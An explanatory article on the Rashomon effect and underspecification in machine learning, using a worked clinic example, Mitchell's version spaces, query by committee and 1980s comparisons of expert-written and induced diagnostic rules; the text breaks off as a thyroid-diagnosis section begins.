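# The Rashomon effect, from induced rule sets to underspecification in deep learning

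## How two rules can fit every case and still disagree

The Rashomon effect is the existence of many different models that fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named it in 2001 after the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. People had noticed the effect earlier, and it applies to any method that builds a predictor from examples, whether that predictor is a list of if-then rules, a decision tree or a neural network. It matters because two models with the same score on all the available data can make opposite predictions about the next patient or loan applicant. This can happen even when a clinic records only three yes-or-no facts about each patient.

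### Four rules for one clinic

Suppose a clinic records whether each patient has a fever, has a rash, and has travelled recently. A laboratory later tests whether the patient has a certain infection. The three facts are the attributes, the laboratory's result is the label, and together they make up one case. The clinic wants a rule that predicts the label from the attributes, so that doctors can act before the result arrives.

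Three yes-or-no attributes allow 2³ = 8 combinations, but this clinic has seen only four of them. General practitioners refer patients to it when fever and rash appear together, and the clinic also examines these patients' relatives, who so far have had neither symptom. Some people in each group have travelled and some have not. Every patient with both symptoms had the infection, and none of the relatives did. Four simple rules then make no error on the clinic's records:

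| Symptoms | Seen at the clinic? | Rule "fever" | Rule "rash" | Rule "fever and rash" | Rule "fever or rash" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | infected | infected | infected | infected |
| Neither | Yes | not infected | not infected | not infected | not infected |
| Fever only | No | infected | not infected | not infected | infected |
| Rash only | No | not infected | infected | not infected | infected |

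A doctor could write these rules by hand, or a program could find them. Building rules, trees or other models automatically from labelled cases is called induction, and those cases are the training set. The program chooses from a hypothesis class, the set of all models it could return. In the standard set-up, which Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) also use in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, it picks the model with the lowest training error, the share of training cases labelled wrongly. Here all four rules tie with a training error of zero.

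All four ignore travel, so they are only some of the possibilities. The clinic's records fix the labels of four combinations and leave the other four open, so 2⁴ = 16 complete labellings fit every recorded case. One of the unseen combinations is a patient with fever, no rash and a recent journey. Eight of the 16 labellings label this patient infected and eight do not, so a vote among them ties, as it does for the other three unseen combinations. The textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, from artint.info, concludes more generally that a learner whose hypothesis class contains every possible assignment of yes and no can conclude nothing about examples it has not seen.

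A learner that does give an answer must therefore prefer some of the 16 labellings to others for a reason outside the records. Whatever produces this preference is called inductive bias, and Mitchell's 1980 paper *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* argues that learners need it. One kind of bias restricts the hypothesis class. If the program may only join attributes with "and", three of the 16 labellings survive: "fever", "rash" and "fever and rash". Rules that mention travel all fail, because some infected patients had stayed at home. If the program may test only a single attribute, two survive. Another kind of bias ranks the candidates, for example by preferring shorter rules, which again leaves "fever" and "rash" tied. Each of these choices shrinks the tie without breaking it. The three "and" rules do vote two to one for "not infected" when a patient has only a fever, but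 that majority comes from the decision to allow "and" and forbid "or", not from the records.

### Why more patients from the same clinic do not help

Developers usually check a model on a held-out test set, which consists of cases drawn at random from the same source as the training cases and kept back to measure accuracy. At this clinic every held-out patient has both symptoms or neither, so all four rules score 100 percent. Collecting more patients from the same source does not help distinguish the rules, because all four agree on those patients too. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat held-out testing as a guarantee only about average performance on future data from the training source.

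More data can reveal cases that are rare, but not cases that never occur. If one patient in a thousand had fever without rash, the chance of missing all such patients would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, among a thousand patients, and less than 1 percent among five thousand. Even finding one such patient would rule out only some of the rules. If that patient is infected, "rash" and "fever and rash" are wrong, but "fever" and "fever or rash" both still fit, and they give opposite answers for a patient with a rash and no fever.

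Now suppose a walk-in clinic adopts one of the four rules. It accepts everyone, so it sees some patients with fever and no rash. Two of the rules label them infected and two do not. The mix of patients has changed, but the infection still relates to the symptoms in the same way. A change in the kind of cases between training and use is called a distribution shift. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu, 2018) gives the realistic example of someone who wants to predict health outcomes in the general population but has data only on people affiliated with universities, who are younger on average and have better access to care.

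The first clinic's fever-and-rash records contain too little information to identify the correct rule, which scores as well as its rivals. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models with equally good held-out performance, and they worry that such models can behave very differently after a shift. In what they call a structural failure, by contrast, a shortcut improves accuracy on the training source, so a sound model would score worse. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions.

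### How far two accurate models can disagree

Real records seldom allow a rule with no errors at all, and then two models can part ways on ordinary patients too. Simple counting limits how often. Let models A and B label the same n cases, and let A be wrong on a of them and B on b. Where both are right, both give the correct label, so they agree. Every disagreement is therefore a case on which at least one of them is wrong, and there are at most a + b such cases. Dividing by n gives

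disagreement(A, B) ≤ error(A) + error(B).

Two models that are each wrong on 1 percent of cases disagree on at most 2 percent. When only two labels exist, the relation becomes exact, because two models that are both wrong have made the same mistake and so agree:

disagreement(A, B) = error(A) + error(B) − 2 × (share of cases on which both are wrong).

Marx and colleagues state that if a competitor's error is at most ε higher than the best model's, the two can disagree on at most a share of cases equal to twice the best model's error plus ε. They also construct a small example that reaches this limit. In the clinic's terms, suppose there are 100 patients, 25 for each combination of fever and rash, and only those with exactly one symptom are infected. A linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each symptom and compares the total with a threshold, can't label all four groups correctly.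 The four best classifiers each get a different group of 25 wrong. Any two of them share no errors, so they disagree on 50 patients, which is the limit of 25 percent plus 25 percent.

On real data, the overlap in errors can be large. Marx and colleagues predicted rearrest using COMPAS, a set of US criminal-justice records published by the news organisation ProPublica. Their best linear classifier was wrong on 32.7 percent of the training cases. They then searched for the linear classifier that disagreed with it most while staying within one percentage point of its error, and found one that was wrong on 33.6 percent. The limit would have allowed the two to disagree on up to 66.3 percent of cases, but they disagreed on only 16.8 percent. By the exact formula, they shared errors on about a quarter of the cases.

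All of this holds for the source on which the errors were measured. To carry the limit over to another source, one needs to know how much the mix of cases has changed. Let W be a number such that no kind of case is more than W times as frequent after the shift as before. Then the kinds of case on which A and B disagree are, taken together, at most W times as frequent as before, and so

disagreement after the shift ≤ W × (error(A) + error(B)),

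with both errors still measured before the shift. Suppose that one patient in a thousand at the first clinic does have fever without rash, that nobody has a rash without fever, and that fever is what indicates the infection. The rule "fever" then makes no errors and the rule "rash" is wrong on 0.1 percent of patients, so the two disagree on 0.1 percent. If one walk-in patient in five has fever without rash, W is 200 and the two rules disagree on 20 percent, exactly what the limit allows. For two models with 1 percent error each, the limit reaches 100 percent at W = 50, and beyond that it excludes nothing.

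Pagnoni and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the error of a single model, which also grows by at most the factor W. They conclude that, as long as W is finite, a learner can still succeed after the shift if it trains on enough cases from the old source to reduce its error there to 1/W of the target error for the new source.

If a kind of case never occurred before, no finite W exists, because no finite multiple of zero is positive. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that, without further assumptions, it may be impossible to estimate a model's error on the new source consistently, however many old cases one has. An argument in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, shows why. Suppose the infection follows fever in one world and rash in another, and the first clinic's records are identical in both. For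 a patient with fever only, the correct label is "infected" in one world and "not infected" in the other, so any answer a learner gives is right in one and wrong in the other. If one walk-in patient in five is of this kind, the learner is wrong on at least 10 percent of all walk-in patients in at least one of the two worlds. This is true of every learning method, because the method receives the same records in both worlds.

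The "further assumptions" usually enter through the hypothesis class. A 2010 theorem by Ben-David and colleagues, which both works discuss, bounds the error after a shift by the sum of three terms: the error before the shift, a measure of how much the disagreement among models in the class differs between the two sources, and the error of the best single model for both sources together. If the class contains only rules about fever and travel, "fever" is the only one that fits the records, so there is no tie. But if the infection follows rash, that rule is wrong on every walk-in patient with fever only, and no rule in the class does well at both clinics. The third term is then large, but the first clinic has no way to measure it.

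### Three meanings of "different models"

Researchers use "different models" to describe three situations that require different evidence. The following sections examine which of these each study showed.

Models can differ in form yet give the same answer in every possible case. A decision tree is a classifier that tests one attribute after another until it reaches a label. Two trees can both express "fever and rash", one testing fever first and the other testing rash first. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, show that such equivalent trees are common. They listed the trees whose training score, an error rate plus a small penalty for each leaf, came within a set margin of the best. The list for the COMPAS dataset held about 12,785 trees, of which only about 2,135 differed in their predictions. For a dataset on shoppers' use of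 coupons, it held 666 trees, of which 55 did. A raw count of good trees can therefore overstate how many different sets of predictions fit the data well by a factor of six or twelve. Marques-Silva (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, agrees that equivalent trees can make up a significant fraction of such a list. But he warns that the method McTavish and colleagues use to detect them can take exponential time and can give wrong answers unless two conditions hold, one of which is hard to guarantee.

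The difference in form still matters. If the thermometer is broken and a patient has no rash, the tree that tests rash first returns "not infected", while a doctor following the other tree can't answer the first question. A common measure of attribute importance also gives fever and rash different scores in the two trees, although the order of the tests is arbitrary.

Models can instead give conflicting answers about patients of the kind they learned from, which Marx and colleagues call predictive multiplicity. This can happen only if at least one model makes errors. The four rules make none at the first clinic, so they cannot disagree there. Two equally accurate models can be wrong about different people, and comparing their answers on individual familiar patients reveals this even though their accuracies are the same. In lending or criminal justice, the choice between two such models can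 decide the outcome for a particular person.

Models can also agree on all familiar cases and differ only on unfamiliar ones, as the four rules do. To show this, a study has to measure both agreement on the old source and disagreement on a new one. Equal held-out accuracy does not establish agreement, since two models with 25 percent error may disagree on half of the familiar cases. Measuring disagreement on the new source requires a stress test, an evaluation of behaviour that held-out accuracy does not measure, and someone has to think of the right test. To the staff of the first clinic, "fever" and "rash" look like two explanations of the same predictions that differ only in form. They would need a patient with only one of the two symptoms to discover that the rules can make different predictions.

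## Version spaces, which keep every rule that fits, 1977 to 1982

The staff of the first clinic could not separate "fever" from "rash" because nobody there had only one of the two symptoms. If a program returns a single rule, its users cannot see this ambiguity. If the program instead keeps every rule that fits the records, it can identify the kind of patient whose record would resolve it. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell developed a way to do this in the late 1970s. He used the term "version space" for the set of all rules in a given language that fit every recorded case. The language is the set of forms a rule may take, such as attributes joined by "and", so it determines the hypothesis class.

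Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, presented the method in the context of Meta-DENDRAL, a Stanford program that learned rules about chemical spectroscopy. It grew out of DENDRAL, an expert system that applied specialists' knowledge to work out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into fragments and records their masses, so DENDRAL needed rules about which bonds break in which molecules. Meta-DENDRAL's task was to find such rules in the measurements. Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg (1971), in *A Heuristic Programming Study of Theory Formation in Science*, had set it the larger aim of reasoning from data to plausible generalisations and then organising these into a unified theory. Buchanan, Smith and colleagues (1976), in *Applications of Artificial Intelligence for Chemical Inference*, reported on automatic rule formation in mass spectrometry.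 The name "version space" fits this work because a rule about a bond can have broader and narrower versions, and Mitchell's algorithm eliminates the versions that conflict with each new observation.

### Candidate elimination at the clinic

Listing every surviving rule quickly becomes impractical. Mitchell's solution was to store only the most specific and the most general members of the version space, as Haussler explains in *Learning Conjunctive Concepts in Structural Domains* (1989). One rule is more general than another if it labels as infected everyone the other does, plus others. For example, "fever" is more general than "fever and rash", but neither "fever" nor "rash" is more general than the other.

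Each rule can require any of the clinic's three attributes to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rules, and a rule that labels nobody infected makes 28. The candidate elimination algorithm starts with "nobody" as its most specific rule and "everyone" as its most general. Given an infected patient, it broadens the specific rule just enough to include that patient and discards any general rule that leaves the patient out. Given an uninfected patient, it discards any specific rule that includes the patient and narrows the general rules just enough to exclude the patient. It keeps a narrowed rule only if that rule is at least as general as some specific one.

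| Patient | Laboratory result | Most specific | Most general | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | nobody | everyone | 28 |
| Fever, rash, travel | infected | fever and rash and travel | everyone | 8 |
| No symptoms, no travel | not infected | fever and rash and travel | fever; rash; travel | 7 |
| Fever, rash, no travel | infected | fever and rash | fever; rash | 3 |
| No symptoms, travel | not infected | fever and rash | fever; rash | 3 |

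The second patient is a healthy relative, whom the rule "everyone" wrongly includes. The program can exclude the relative by requiring a fever, a rash or a journey, so the general boundary goes from one rule to three. The third patient was infected without having travelled, so the program removes travel from both boundaries. The fourth changes nothing, because all the remaining rules already classify this patient correctly.

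The two boundaries are enough to recover the whole version space. Any rule in the language that lies between them includes every infected patient, because the specific rule does, and excludes every uninfected one, because the general rule above it does. Here the boundaries contain all three surviving rules. "Fever or rash" also fits all four patients, but it is missing because the language joins requirements only with "and". The only rule in this language that includes the infected traveller, a non-traveller with only fever and a non-traveller with only rash is "everyone", which wrongly includes the healthy relatives.

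To classify a new patient, the program checks the patient against every surviving rule. A patient with both symptoms satisfies the most specific rule and therefore all the others, so the program answers "infected". A patient with neither symptom satisfies none of the general rules, so it answers "not infected". A patient with only a fever satisfies "fever" but not the other two rules, so the program can report doubt or ask for a laboratory test. A positive result leaves only "fever". A negative result leaves "rash" and "fever and rash", and testing a patient with a rash and no fever would eliminate one of them.

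The remaining rules can all agree and still be wrong if the language cannot express the true rule. Suppose the patient with fever only turns out to be infected, which leaves "fever" as the only rule that fits. The program will now label a patient with rash only "not infected" and report no doubt. If the infection actually follows "fever or rash", that answer is wrong. The program could not detect the error until a laboratory confirmed the infection in such a patient, and then no rule in the language would fit the records.

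### Why a wider language does not help

If the language admits every possible rule, it can't exclude the right one, but the records then give no basis for predicting whether an unseen patient is infected. Mitchell's 1980 paper on the need for biases explains why, and a counting proof makes the point exact. Suppose there are N possible descriptions of a patient and the records contain k of them. In a language that can express every labelling, 2^(N−k) labellings fit the records. For any description x that is not in the records, we can pair each of these labellings with the one that differs from it only at x. Both fit the records, because x is not in them, and exactly one labels x infected. Therefore, for every unseen description, half of the labellings that fit the records label it infected and half do not.

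At the clinic, where N is 8 and k is 4, 16 labellings fit the records, from "fever and rash", the most specific, to "fever or rash", the most general. For each unseen description, half of them label the patient infected. This even split remains for any description still unseen, however many records are added. With ten yes-or-no attributes and 1,000 of the 1,024 possible descriptions on record, about 16.8 million labellings still fit, and half of them label any given unseen patient infected.

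The proof counts every labelling equally. It shows the need for bias, but not that infections are random. Mitchell defined bias, in a passage that Gordon and desJardins quote, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the cases. As artint.info notes, people sometimes call candidate elimination unbiased because it adds no preference beyond the choice of language. At the clinic, however, that choice alone narrowed 16 labellings to three. Methods that build decision trees can express every labelling, so their bias comes from a preference for small trees and from the order in which they search for one.

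How much a restriction helps is something one can calculate. Haussler (1986), in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, measured the bias of several common languages, tied it directly to learning performance and used the results to design algorithms. A simple count shows the connection. Suppose a language contains H rules, one of them correct, and the program sees m cases drawn at random. A rule that is wrong on more than a share ε of all cases labels all m of them correctly with probability below (1 − ε)^m. The chance that any such rule survives is therefore below

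H × (1 − ε)^m.

With 20 yes-or-no attributes, the "and" language has about 3.5 billion rules. After 237 cases, the chance that any rule with more than 10 percent error remains in the version space is below 5 percent. A language that can express every labelling has 2 to the power 1,048,576 rules, and the same formula gives about 6.9 million cases, more than six times the number of possible descriptions. The guarantee from 237 cases holds only for the source they came from, and only if the correct rule is in the language.

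Dietterich (1989), in *Limitations on Inductive Learning*, examined the claim that learning from examples can reach only a small fraction of all possible hypotheses. He tested three algorithms on concepts defined over yes-or-no attributes: one that returns the most specific "and" rule; ID3, which builds decision trees; and backpropagation, which trains neural networks. All three performed very poorly.

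### Wrong labels and exploding boundaries

The method assumes that every label is correct. Suppose the laboratory mixes up two samples and reports that a relative with neither symptom is infected. The specific rule must then broaden to include this person, which makes it include everyone. The healthy relatives then rule it out, which leaves the version space empty. One wrong label among thousands of cases can cause this, and the program can't find the error because it stores boundaries instead of cases.

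The version space can also become empty because the language cannot express the correct rule, and the program cannot distinguish this from a laboratory error. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) pointed out that a concept may be impossible to describe, and therefore to learn, in an unsuitable language. They proposed a framework that extends the language automatically, using several sources of knowledge to recommend plausible additions. Allowing "or" at the clinic would bring back "fever or rash", but more rules would then fit, so the program would have to test more patients before its rules agreed.

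Even with perfect labels, the boundaries can become too large for any computer to store. Suppose a clinic records 40 symptoms. One infected patient has all of them. Each of 20 healthy people lacks two, and no two of them lack the same symptom. A rule that excludes a healthy person must require at least one of the two symptoms that person lacks. Each of the most general rules requires exactly one symptom from every pair, so there are 2²⁰ of them, about a million, after 21 cases. The specific boundary remains a single rule that requires all 40 symptoms.

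In 1989 Haussler found that version spaces behave worse when each case describes two objects instead of one. If a clinic examined couples, the program could match the rule "one partner has a fever and the other a rash" to each couple in two ways, because the rule does not specify which partner is which. In such languages both boundaries can grow exponentially with the number of cases. Even deciding whether any rule fits the records is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every problem as the problems grow.

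For simple "and" rules, the difficulty comes from how Mitchell stored the version space. *Polynomial-Time Learning with Version Spaces* replaces the boundaries with a representation whose worst-case computation grows only polynomially with the amount of data. *Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets* (Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt, 1997) dispenses with boundaries. A program can add the new patient to the records as infected and check whether any rule fits, then do the same with the patient as uninfected. If a rule fits both times, the surviving rules disagree about that patient. With 40 symptoms this takes a moment, because the program only needs to find everything the infected patients share and check that no healthy person shares all of it. Hirsh and colleagues show that efficient reasoning with version spaces is possible exactly when this consistency check is efficient, so a general shortcut for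 couples is unlikely.

### Disagreement as a guide to the next case

If the surviving models disagree on a case, learning its label would eliminate some of them. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky built a method on this in *Query by Committee* (1992), for models with continuously varying weights, where the version space has infinitely many members. They used the term "version space" but not candidate elimination. They did not cite Mitchell, but they did cite two works co-written by Haussler, who had analysed Mitchell's method, so the term probably reached them that way. It was already in use in learning theory, where *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves* also defined the version space as all concepts consistent with the labels so far.

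The ideal question would divide the version space in half, because either answer would eliminate half the candidates and yield one bit of information. For most models, nobody can measure the sizes of the two parts. Seung and colleagues therefore draw a committee, an even number of models chosen at random from the version space, and look for a case that half of them label positive and half negative. They obtain its label, draw a new committee from the models that still fit, and repeat.

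Their simplest test is a guessing game. A hidden number lies between 0 and 1, and each question reveals whether it is higher or lower than another number. The version space is the interval that remains, and the probability that a guess drawn at random from it misclassifies a new number is one third of the interval's length. With random questions, the average error after P answers is 2/(3(P + 2)), or 5.6 percent after ten. Most random questions soon fall outside the interval, where the answer is already certain. If each question halves the interval instead, the error after ten answers is about 0.03 percent. As the committee grows, its questions come closer to halving the interval each time.

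Seung and colleagues obtained the same contrast for perceptrons, simple neural networks that act as linear classifiers. Error fell exponentially with the number of cases when a committee chose them, but only in inverse proportion to that number when they were chosen at random. Until there were more cases than weights, though, a committee of two did hardly better than random choice. Finding a case that the committee disagrees on also takes longer as the error shrinks, because good models seldom disagree. Both tests were toy problems with error-free labels and a model class that contained a correct model, and the paper leaves open whether the result extends to other models.

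In *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) later credited the term "version space" to Mitchell and proved the exponential decrease in error for perceptrons. Their two-member committee chooses its questions from the ordinary stream of unlabelled cases. An earlier system that constructed its own questions had trouble with handwriting because many of the images it generated contained no recognisable character.

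They also show that halving the version space does not always reduce the error. Suppose the clinic wants to find one temperature threshold for children and another for adults. Questions about children alone can halve the number of remaining possibilities every time without making the adult threshold any less uncertain. A committee that chooses from the ordinary stream avoids this problem, because as the children's threshold becomes clear, most of its disagreements concern adults.

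This reliance on the ordinary stream of patients also keeps the committee from finding disagreements about patients who never come. After the first three patients in the table, "fever", "rash" and "fever and rash" agree about everyone at the first clinic. With a tolerance of 1 percent error and a 5 percent allowance for unlucky samples, the procedure of Freund and colleagues stops after about 700 more patients without a disagreement. It then predicts with a rule drawn at random from the three, which will always be right at that clinic. At the walk-in clinic, where one patient in five has fever without rash, two rules drawn at random from the three give different answers for such a patient four times in nine. If the procedure were still running there, it would call for a laboratory test after about eleven patients on average.

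## Experts and induced rules compared on the same cases, 1980 to 1990

Mitchell's version spaces start from labelled cases, but most expert systems of the 1980s took their rules from people. A computer specialist called a knowledge engineer interviewed an expert, wrote the answers as if-then rules, tested them on cases and took the mistakes back to the expert. Metfessel and O'Rorke (1990), in *An overview of some recent machine learning research and applications*, report that the interviews could go on for months because engineer and expert often lacked a common vocabulary. Experts also could not put into words much of what they had learned from practice. Engineers called this difficulty the "knowledge engineering bottleneck". Quinlan, who developed the tree-building program ID3, pointed out in 1986 that it gave programs that learn rules from cases a practical use.

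Michalski, Davis and colleagues (1983) describe in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* how they built PLANT/ds, an expert system for soybean diseases, at the University of Illinois. They first chose 41 attributes that a grower could easily report, such as the month, the rainfall and the spots on the leaves. They then listed the values each attribute could take, separating two values only where the difference might change a diagnosis. Finally, they turned the plant pathologists' accounts of how they diagnose each disease into rules with numerical weights. Bacterial pustule, for example, is most likely in August, so its rule gives the month a weight of 1 in August, 0.8 in July or September, 0.6 in June and 0.2 otherwise. The 0.8 stands for the expert's words "less likely". Another engineer could have written 0.7 after the same interview, so even one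 expert's account does not determine a single rule set.

### When two specialists give different rules

With two experts, the rules could differ much more. Many projects avoided the problem by working with only one, whose single vocabulary and line of reasoning made contradictions among the rules less likely. Mittal and Dym (1985), in *Knowledge Acquisition from Multiple Experts*, objected that relying on one person makes it hard to judge whether the task is suitable and to acquire the detailed knowledge it requires. Their article, which they call anecdotal, describes the advantages of a diverse group of experts. Relying on one expert also hides alternative rules. At the first clinic, a doctor who diagnoses by fever is right exactly as often as one who diagnoses by rash, and an engineer who interviews only one of them does not learn of the other rule.

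An engineer could instead bring several experts together and have them settle on one set of rules. This is reasonable in a well-established science, where the experts probably already share terms and distinctions. Shaw and Gaines (1989), in *Comparing Conceptual Structures*, argue that engineers mostly built expert systems in fields that were not yet well established. In those fields, social pressure could produce an agreement that none of the experts really held, which the system would then present as the view of the field. Shaw and Gaines advise engineers to bring differences into the open and let the experts explain them.

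The remaining option was to keep the experts' models separate. Shaw and Gaines cite Aquinas, a tool by Boose and Bradshaw that lets a user ask for dissenting opinions, and suggest labelling each rule with the name of the expert it came from. This preserves the disagreement but leaves the user, who is usually the person least able to do so, to choose between the answers.

### Four ways in which two experts can relate

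Before choosing among these options, an engineer needs to know whether two experts disagree about the cases or only about words. The method of Shaw and Gaines begins with a list of concrete items that all the experts accept, which at a clinic could be five past patients. Each doctor, working alone, names attributes that distinguish the patients, such as "mild" against "severe", and rates every patient on each attribute from 1 to 5. Each doctor then rates the same patients on the other doctor's attributes, without seeing the other's ratings. A program compares the rows. The scores that Shaw and Gaines print follow the formula

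match = 100 × (1 − sum of the differences / largest possible sum),

so identical rows score 100. With five patients and a scale from 1 to 5, the largest possible sum is 5 × 4 = 20. Shaw and Gaines treat a score above 80 as a match and a score below 70 as a mismatch. They distinguish four outcomes, which these invented ratings illustrate:

| Outcome | Doctor A's ratings of patients 1 to 5 | Doctor B's ratings of patients 1 to 5 | Match |
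|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus: same word, same distinction | "mild–severe": 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | "mild–severe": 1, 2, 4, 4, 5 | 95 |
| Conflict: same word, different distinctions | "not acute–acute": 5, 1, 4, 1, 3 | "not acute–acute": 1, 2, 5, 4, 3 | 55 |
| Correspondence: different words, same distinction | "stayed at home–travelled": 1, 5, 1, 5, 2 | "local–imported illness": 1, 5, 2, 5, 1 | 90 |
| Contrast: different words, different distinctions | "calm–anxious": 4, 4, 1, 1, 3 | closest attribute, "unlikely–likely to relapse": 1, 4, 4, 1, 2 | 65 |

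In the second row, doctor A calls an illness acute when it began suddenly, and doctor B when it needs urgent treatment. They could disagree about whether patient 1 is acute while agreeing on everything that happened to the patient. In the third row, they use different words and would probably write rules that look different, but the rules would sort these five patients in nearly the same way.

Shaw and Gaines tried the method on three geographers who specialised in techniques for drawing a continuous map from scattered measurements. Geographer B rated 11 techniques on the 12 attributes that geographer A had named. Four attributes scored above 80, five below 60, and three in between. One of the lowest scores, 47.7, was for whether a technique requires a model. Geographer A thought that probability mapping requires one, but geographer B disagreed. When asked, they explained that they meant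 different things by "model".

When each geographer used their own attributes, 10 of A's 16 closely matched one of B's. Three of the 10, including how far apart two places can be and still have related values, matched the same attribute of B's, "local–global", and a fourth attribute of A's missed the threshold for matching it by less than a point. Shaw and Gaines conclude that A had a richer set of concepts, but that these did not necessarily make new distinctions among the techniques listed so far. A new technique might separate the four attributes. Shaw and Gaines found no clear contrast between A and B, who worked closely together. Geographer C had a counterpart for only 31 percent of A's attributes, which they attribute to a different point of view or background.

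The same experts' scores varied between comparisons. The attribute "honours data points" scored 50 when B used A's wording and 86.5 when the program compared each geographer's own version. Shaw and Gaines think the gap probably arose because the geographers had discussed the first set of ratings before they produced the second.

A high match also depends on which items are on the list. Suppose a sixth patient returned from abroad last week but caught the infection from a relative at home. Doctor A rates this patient 5 for travel and doctor B rates the illness 1 for imported, so the match between the two attributes falls from 90 to 75. Shaw and Gaines write that a comparison on listed items only approximates the concepts behind the ratings, because critical items may be missing, and that an expert may reject an apparent match by adding an item as a counter-example. The two models then agree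 on every familiar case but disagree on an unfamiliar one. Shaw and Gaines treat this discovery as a step in the negotiation between experts and do not measure how often it happens. Their ratings also concern the attributes that go into a diagnosis, not the diagnosis itself.

### Soybean diseases, 1980

In 1980, Michalski and Chilausky compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases, in a study reprinted as *Knowledge Acquisition by Encoding Expert Rules versus Computer Induction from Examples* (1999). They were motivated by the great deal of time and effort it takes to encode experts' knowledge directly. One rule set came from plant pathologists' descriptions. The other came from AQ, a program that starts from a case of a disease and widens its description as far as it can without covering cases of other diseases. AQ learned from 290 diagnosed cases, and Michalski and Chilausky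 then used both rule sets to diagnose 340 others.

The two rule sets had very different forms. In the experts' rules, the important conditions for a disease contribute 80 percent of its score and the confirming ones 20 percent. A plant found in August with mildew on the upper surface of its leaves, in normal rainfall and temperature, meets all three important conditions for powdery mildew and one of the two confirming ones, so powdery mildew scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The plant also meets six of the seven important conditions for downy mildew and one of the two confirming ones, which gives 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.79. The system names powdery mildew first and lists downy mildew as an alternative because the scores are within 0.2 of each other. If the mildew is on the lower surface instead, downy mildew scores 0.9 and powdery mildew 0.64, which is below the cut-off of 0.65, so the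 system doesn't list powdery mildew.

The induced rules do not separate important symptoms from confirming ones. Each rule is a set of alternatives, and each alternative is a list of conditions joined by "and". The rule for purple seed stain has two alternatives. The first lists eight conditions, including purple seeds. The second requires only normal leaves, abnormal seeds and normal seed size, so any plant that meets those three conditions gets the full score, whatever the colour of its seeds. This can work as long as few plants with other diseases meet the same conditions. But a plant with a seed disease missing from the system's list could also meet them, and a pathologist who looks for purple seeds would not mistake that disease for purple seed stain. The comparison could not reveal this difference, because every test case had one of the listed diseases.

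Michalski and colleagues give these results for the 340 cases:

| | Experts' rules | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease named first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease named first or as an alternative | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Diagnoses listed per case | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The rule sets were far from equally accurate, so the comparison is not an example of the Rashomon effect. The percentages in the first row correspond to 244 correct first diagnoses for the experts' rules and 332 for the induced rules, or 96 errors against 8. The induced rules must therefore have been right and the experts' rules wrong in at least 96 − 8 = 88 cases. The two sets can't have named different diseases first in more than 96 + 8 = 104 cases, so in at least 85 percent of their disagreements one set was right and the other wrong.

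The two rule sets nearly tie on the looser measure in the second row, but a system that lists almost three diseases for each plant has an easier task. In general, more rule sets will tie on a looser measure. Michalski and colleagues also experimented to choose a cut-off and a method of combining scores for each rule set separately. If they used the 340 test cases for this, the results in both columns are somewhat too favourable.

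Plant pathologists had diagnosed the cases, so the experts' rules failed to reproduce pathologists' first diagnoses more than a quarter of the time. Experts may know more than they can state, or the formal rules may have misrepresented what the pathologists told the engineers. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Two collections of the same disease

The soybean data later became a standard test for learning programs, and Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham, tried to reproduce the comparison. Bloedorn (1992) passed her notes on to the public data archive at the University of California, Irvine, in *Soybean data explanation*. She counted 15 diseases and 35 attributes in the 1980 study, compared with 17 diseases and 41 attributes in PLANT/ds. She wrote to Michalski that she could not reproduce the results for the experts' rules, even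 simple ones such as the rule for brown stem rot. She also found contradictions in the archive's file, including 144 cases in which the plant was recorded as having a normal stem but also as having fallen over. Edwards concluded that somebody had probably swapped the "yes" and "no" codes.

Edwards's most interesting finding concerns Phyllosticta leaf spot. The experts' rule requires normal or higher rainfall, while the induced rule requires normal or lower rainfall. The archive's test file has ten cases of the disease, four in low rainfall and six in normal rainfall, so all ten meet the induced condition but only six meet the experts'. Michalski's laboratory sent Edwards a second file with 17 cases, nine in normal rainfall and eight in high. All 17 meet the experts' condition, but only nine meet the induced one.

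If the data are correct, this is a distribution shift that reverses which of the two rules performs better. But the file is known to contain errors, so it could just as well be another coding mistake, and Edwards judged that nobody could tell from the available information which rainfall values were correct. She also found that choosing between them made little difference to overall performance. The system identified half of the Phyllosticta cases whether she changed the rule to fit the data or the data to fit the rule.

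Her re-analysis of the experts' rules also helps explain why their first choice was so often wrong even though the correct disease was on the list. Four diseases account for 202 of the 340 test cases, and three of them produce spots on the leaves. In her run, the rules suggested Alternaria leaf spot for all 51 cases of frog-eye leaf spot. She used her own method of combining scores, so her figures are not directly comparable with the published ones.

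### Thyroid disorders, credit and chest pain

Researchers could also compare induced rules with hand-built ones in thyroid diagnosis. The Garvan Institute in Sydney had put an expert system called Garvan ES-1 into routine use in 1984 to interpret thyroid tests. In *Inductive knowledge acquisition* (1987), Quinlan, who developed ID3, worked with Compton and others behind Garvan ES-1 on a case study of induction.

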